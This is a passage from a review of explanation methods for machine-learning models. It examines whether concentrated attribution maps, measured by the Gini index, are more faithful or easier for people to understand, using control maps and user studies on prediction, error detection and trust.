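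Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, describe the same gap in tests that remove the top-ranked features and retrain the model. If two features carry the same information, the model may use only one. If that one is removed, the retrained model can switch to the other and keep its accuracy, which makes a correct attribution look bad. Features with negative scores cause a similar problem, because they are removed last but often contain useful information. This may help explain why an earlier retraining study rated many popular methods no better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, or removing features in order of absolute score, which is the order used in the attribution concentration curve.

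Yang and Kim's removal check is therefore essential. They also trained scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in one to ten of the ten scene classes. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points when dogs appeared only in that class and by 14 points when they appeared in six classes, but it did not lower accuracy when they appeared in seven. Assuming that the dog's importance declined steadily would have given the wrong reference.

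A more decisive experiment would vary how many features matter. A researcher could write additive models with 20 inputs, let 1, 5, 10 or all 20 have equal effects, and apply the same explanation methods to each. The correct attributions would be known from the model, and their Gini indices would be 0.95, 0.75, 0.50 and 0. The most concentrated method would stay the most accurate throughout if concentration were a general sign of faithfulness, but other methods would overtake it as the number of important features grew if concentration only suited sparse models. The FunnyBirds comparison comes fairly close to reporting both concentration and faithfulness, but it tested part removal and the Gini index on different images and networks.

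### Controls for an evaluator

An evaluator could catch most of the problems above by putting four artificial maps through the same processing and tests as the real map. This would take little compute compared with training a new network.

| Control | Gini index | Expected result in a sound faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copy of the map | Same as the original | No better than a random ranking |
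| Squared copy | Usually higher | Unchanged in ranking tests |
| Fixed central map | Depends on its width | Poor, unless the evidence is usually central |
| Random spike | 1 − 1/d | No better than a random ranking |

A map unrelated to the model would outscore all 19 of its shuffled copies only one time in 20. Shuffling single pixels turns a smooth map into speckle, which scores better on some deletion tests. For coarse maps, the evaluator should instead shuffle whole patches or use another image's map, to preserve the smoothness.

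Squaring signed scores can change their order, so the squared copy needs its original signs restored. Any change in a ranking test's result then points to a fault in the code or a threshold that depends on the sizes of the scores. A test that uses magnitudes should give a different result for the copy. If squaring improves that result, the original scores may be too flat, although SaCo shows that a magnitude test's result can also improve for other reasons.

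A central map is most useful when it is as concentrated as the method under test. A Gini index of 0.8 requires a standard deviation of about an eighth of the image's width, according to the formula for a narrow bump. The map also scores well on stability because it never changes. Its localisation score is a baseline that the method under test should beat.

A random spike, which puts all the attribution on one randomly chosen pixel, shows how often a map can pass a localisation test by luck. In Hedström and colleagues' data, the box around the object covers about 35% of an MNIST image, so the spike falls inside it about 35% of the time. In a deletion test on a 224 × 224 image, the spike leaves the other 50,175 pixels tied at zero. Software that breaks ties by position would then remove them row by row, so the evaluator has to put the tied pixels in random order.

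## Studies with people

Many researchers value concentration even if it indicates little about faithfulness, because they expect short explanations to be easier to understand. Suwal and colleagues make this claim about the Gini index. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), on explanations of object detectors, makes the same claim about the ratio of a map's highest score to its mean, and adds that such focus can affect users' trust. Gomez and colleagues are more cautious and want researchers to test all such metrics with users.

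"Easier to understand" can mean at least three things. People may read the explanation faster and with less effort, predict the model's behavior better, or notice more of the model's mistakes. An explanation that helps with one of these doesn't necessarily help with the others.

### Feature counts and the Gini index

Most of the relevant experiments vary the number of features shown, which is different from varying the Gini index. Suppose a model has eight features. An attribution that divides its mass equally between two of them has a Gini index of 0.75. An attribution that gives 93% of its mass to one feature and 1% to each of the other seven has a Gini index of 0.805. The second is more concentrated, but a person has eight nonzero scores to read instead of two.

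A feature count can also come from a software setting. *UniCoMTE* (2025), which explains classifications of heart recordings, measures comprehensibility by counting the features in each explanation. Its comparison includes LIME, which returns the ten most influential features by default. That count stays the same whether the features have equal scores or one dominates.

If people do better with two features than with eight, that is a reason to show fewer features. It doesn't establish that dividing the scores more unequally would help when all the features stay on the screen, as they usually do in an image map.

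### Reading time and effort

The evidence that short explanations save time is fairly good. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules that supposedly determined which meals or medicines suited an alien. Nobody has prior knowledge of aliens, so people had to use the rules. The researchers wrote the rule sets by hand, each with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 output terms per line. After they excluded people who failed the practice questions, 59 remained in the meal version and 69 in the medicine version.

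Each extra line added about 1.0 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly about meals, and 1.2 seconds for medicines. According to the paper's text, this effect was significant only for meals, but the p-values in its table suggest that it was significant only for medicines. People also rated ten-line rule sets as harder to use than two-line ones, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

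Length had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this made any difficulty show up in response times instead.

The kind of complexity mattered more than the length. Each additional concept added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever they used it than when a separate line defined and named it. A concentration measure can't detect such differences.

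Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) came closer to varying concentration itself in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They showed 65 graduate students plain-gradient maps for ten images from each of two datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image had three maps, one from a network with ordinary training, one from a network with adversarial training, and one from a network with adversarial training plus a step that blurs its internal features. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The faithfulness score is ROAD, the deletion test from the pruning studies, and higher is better.

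| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Enough information (rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Both ratings rose by about a point from the first network to the second, and the Gini index rose too. But the rating for information rose by another 0.34 with the third network, whose maps were very slightly less concentrated. Some students described the adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete" and praised the third network's maps for matching the object better. So people seem to like maps without speckle, and concentration explains at most part of that preference. The study collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could predict the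 networks' behavior or catch their errors.

### Predicting the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments the two models' predictions were identical after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

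In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

The design also bears on concentration, because the eight-feature model had the same intercept as the two-feature model and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. Since the rounded predictions agreed to the nearest $100,000, the other six features together moved the price of an ordinary apartment by less than that. Floor area alone, at $1,000 per square foot, adds $788,000 for a 788-square-foot apartment. People could have ignored the six extra features and still predicted the model's output well, but evidently they didn't ignore them. The number of features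 listed may therefore matter even when a few account for nearly all of the prediction. This is only a hint, because some of the six effects may have been large and cancelled out.

An explanation can also be too short. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, trained five models that each pick a fixed share of a text's words, from 10% to 50%, and classify the text from those words. They showed 110 online workers movie reviews with all the other words hidden and asked whether each full review was positive or negative. As a control, they showed the same number of randomly chosen words.

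If the visible words share the attribution mass equally, a rationale covering 10% of the text has a Gini index of 0.9 and one covering 50% has an index of 0.5. The random words have the same index at each length, so they serve the same purpose as a shuffled map. With 10% of the text, people were right 61% of the time with the model's words and 63% with random ones. At greater lengths, people did better with the model's words, and the benefit began to level off at around 40% of the text. At that length, the F1 score, which combines missed and false answers, was about 0.8 with the model's words and 0.7 with random ones.

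The most concentrated rationales were therefore no better than random words. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how concentration affects prediction, but each length came from a different model. The researchers also used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so people could succeed by judging the review itself, without learning anything about how the model worked.

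Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided that problem by hiding the explanations during the test. Their 1,150 participants studied five images at a time with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images without any map. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied without maps, so anything above 1 is an improvement. The control was a map of visually striking regions, made without using the model.

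| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significant improvements for the husky model, as did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaf model. No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the husky model relied on the background, which a coarse map shows well, while the leaf model relied on fine details such as veins. If so, the useful level of detail depends on what the model uses, and no single degree of concentration would suit both models.

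They also compared usefulness with complexity, measured by how well each map compresses as a JPEG. Simpler maps were clearly more useful for the husky model, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. Unlike a Gini index, JPEG file size doesn't measure concentration, since a map with a broad, smooth highlighted area can also compress well.

Scores on deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric didn't predict which maps would help people. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues find this alarming for the field. The mismatch may be partly due to the metrics' poor reliability, since a deletion test can rank random attribution scores highly. People may also fail to extract the information a faithful map contains.

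### Noticing the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people catch a model's errors, using an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. At $350,000 per bathroom, the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the model's price, more than the $726,000 added by the floor area. People who saw the coefficients could have spotted this, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see them.

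The number of features did not strongly affect how well people caught errors, so the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Seeing the model's two coefficients made people correct the price less. This difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The difference was also absent from the third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself.

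The short, visible model was therefore the easiest for people to predict, but its mistakes were not the easiest to correct. On ordinary apartments, people followed its predictions no more closely than those of the hidden eight-feature model, although following either model more closely would have improved their estimates.

The husky experiment gives a more hopeful result. The model was wrong on half of the images, so a person who always named the animal correctly would have matched its answers only 50% of the time. In the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps matched 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. The Grad-CAM group had evidently learned to anticipate some of the model's errors, even though the maps were coarse. However, Colin and colleagues designed the fox experiment to test whether maps help people understand a model's failures, and none of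 the maps helped in that experiment.

### Whether a concentrated map persuades

A concentrated map could do harm if people assume it is accurate because it is neat. For example, a classifier might label huskies as wolves whenever there is snow. A faithful map would spread over the snow, and a viewer might notice the problem. If an unfaithful map instead had one bright spot on the animal's eyes, a viewer who believed it would think the model relied on the animal and would probably trust it on the next husky in the snow.

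The ratings collected by Bhusal and colleagues fit this worry. Trust was about a point higher for the adversarial network than for the ordinary one, while the ROAD score barely changed and fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST. The adversarial networks were also about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images. So people trusted classifications from the less accurate networks more when the maps looked cleaner. That doesn't prove the trust was misplaced, since the networks may have classified the displayed images correctly.

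Psychology offers some reasons to expect the effect. Lage and colleagues cite Lombrozo's finding that people prefer simple, highly probable explanations. They also mention the idea that longer explanations might make people think more carefully. People might then find a concentrated map more appealing and be less likely to scrutinize it.

Research on written explanations suggests the opposite. Lage and colleagues describe a clinical decision support study by Bussone and colleagues, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust and led people to rely too much on the system. Short explanations, or none, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a similar pattern in neuroradiology, where detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which wordiness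 increased trust. These accounts are second-hand and concern prose, and a long paragraph may persuade through a fluency that a diffuse heat map lacks.

People may not examine a bad explanation of either kind more closely. In another clinical experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that decisions took 36.0 seconds with no explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined. The correctness of the explanation did not significantly affect the time.

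None of these studies isolates the risk, because none compares a concentrated and a diffuse version of the same unfaithful map. An experimenter could do this with one image classifier and a set of predictions, half of them wrong. Some people would see the real map for each image, and others would see a map borrowed from a different image, either with its original scores or with the scores squared to make it more concentrated. If people accepted more wrong predictions with the squared version of the borrowed map than with the original, the concentration itself would be misleading them.
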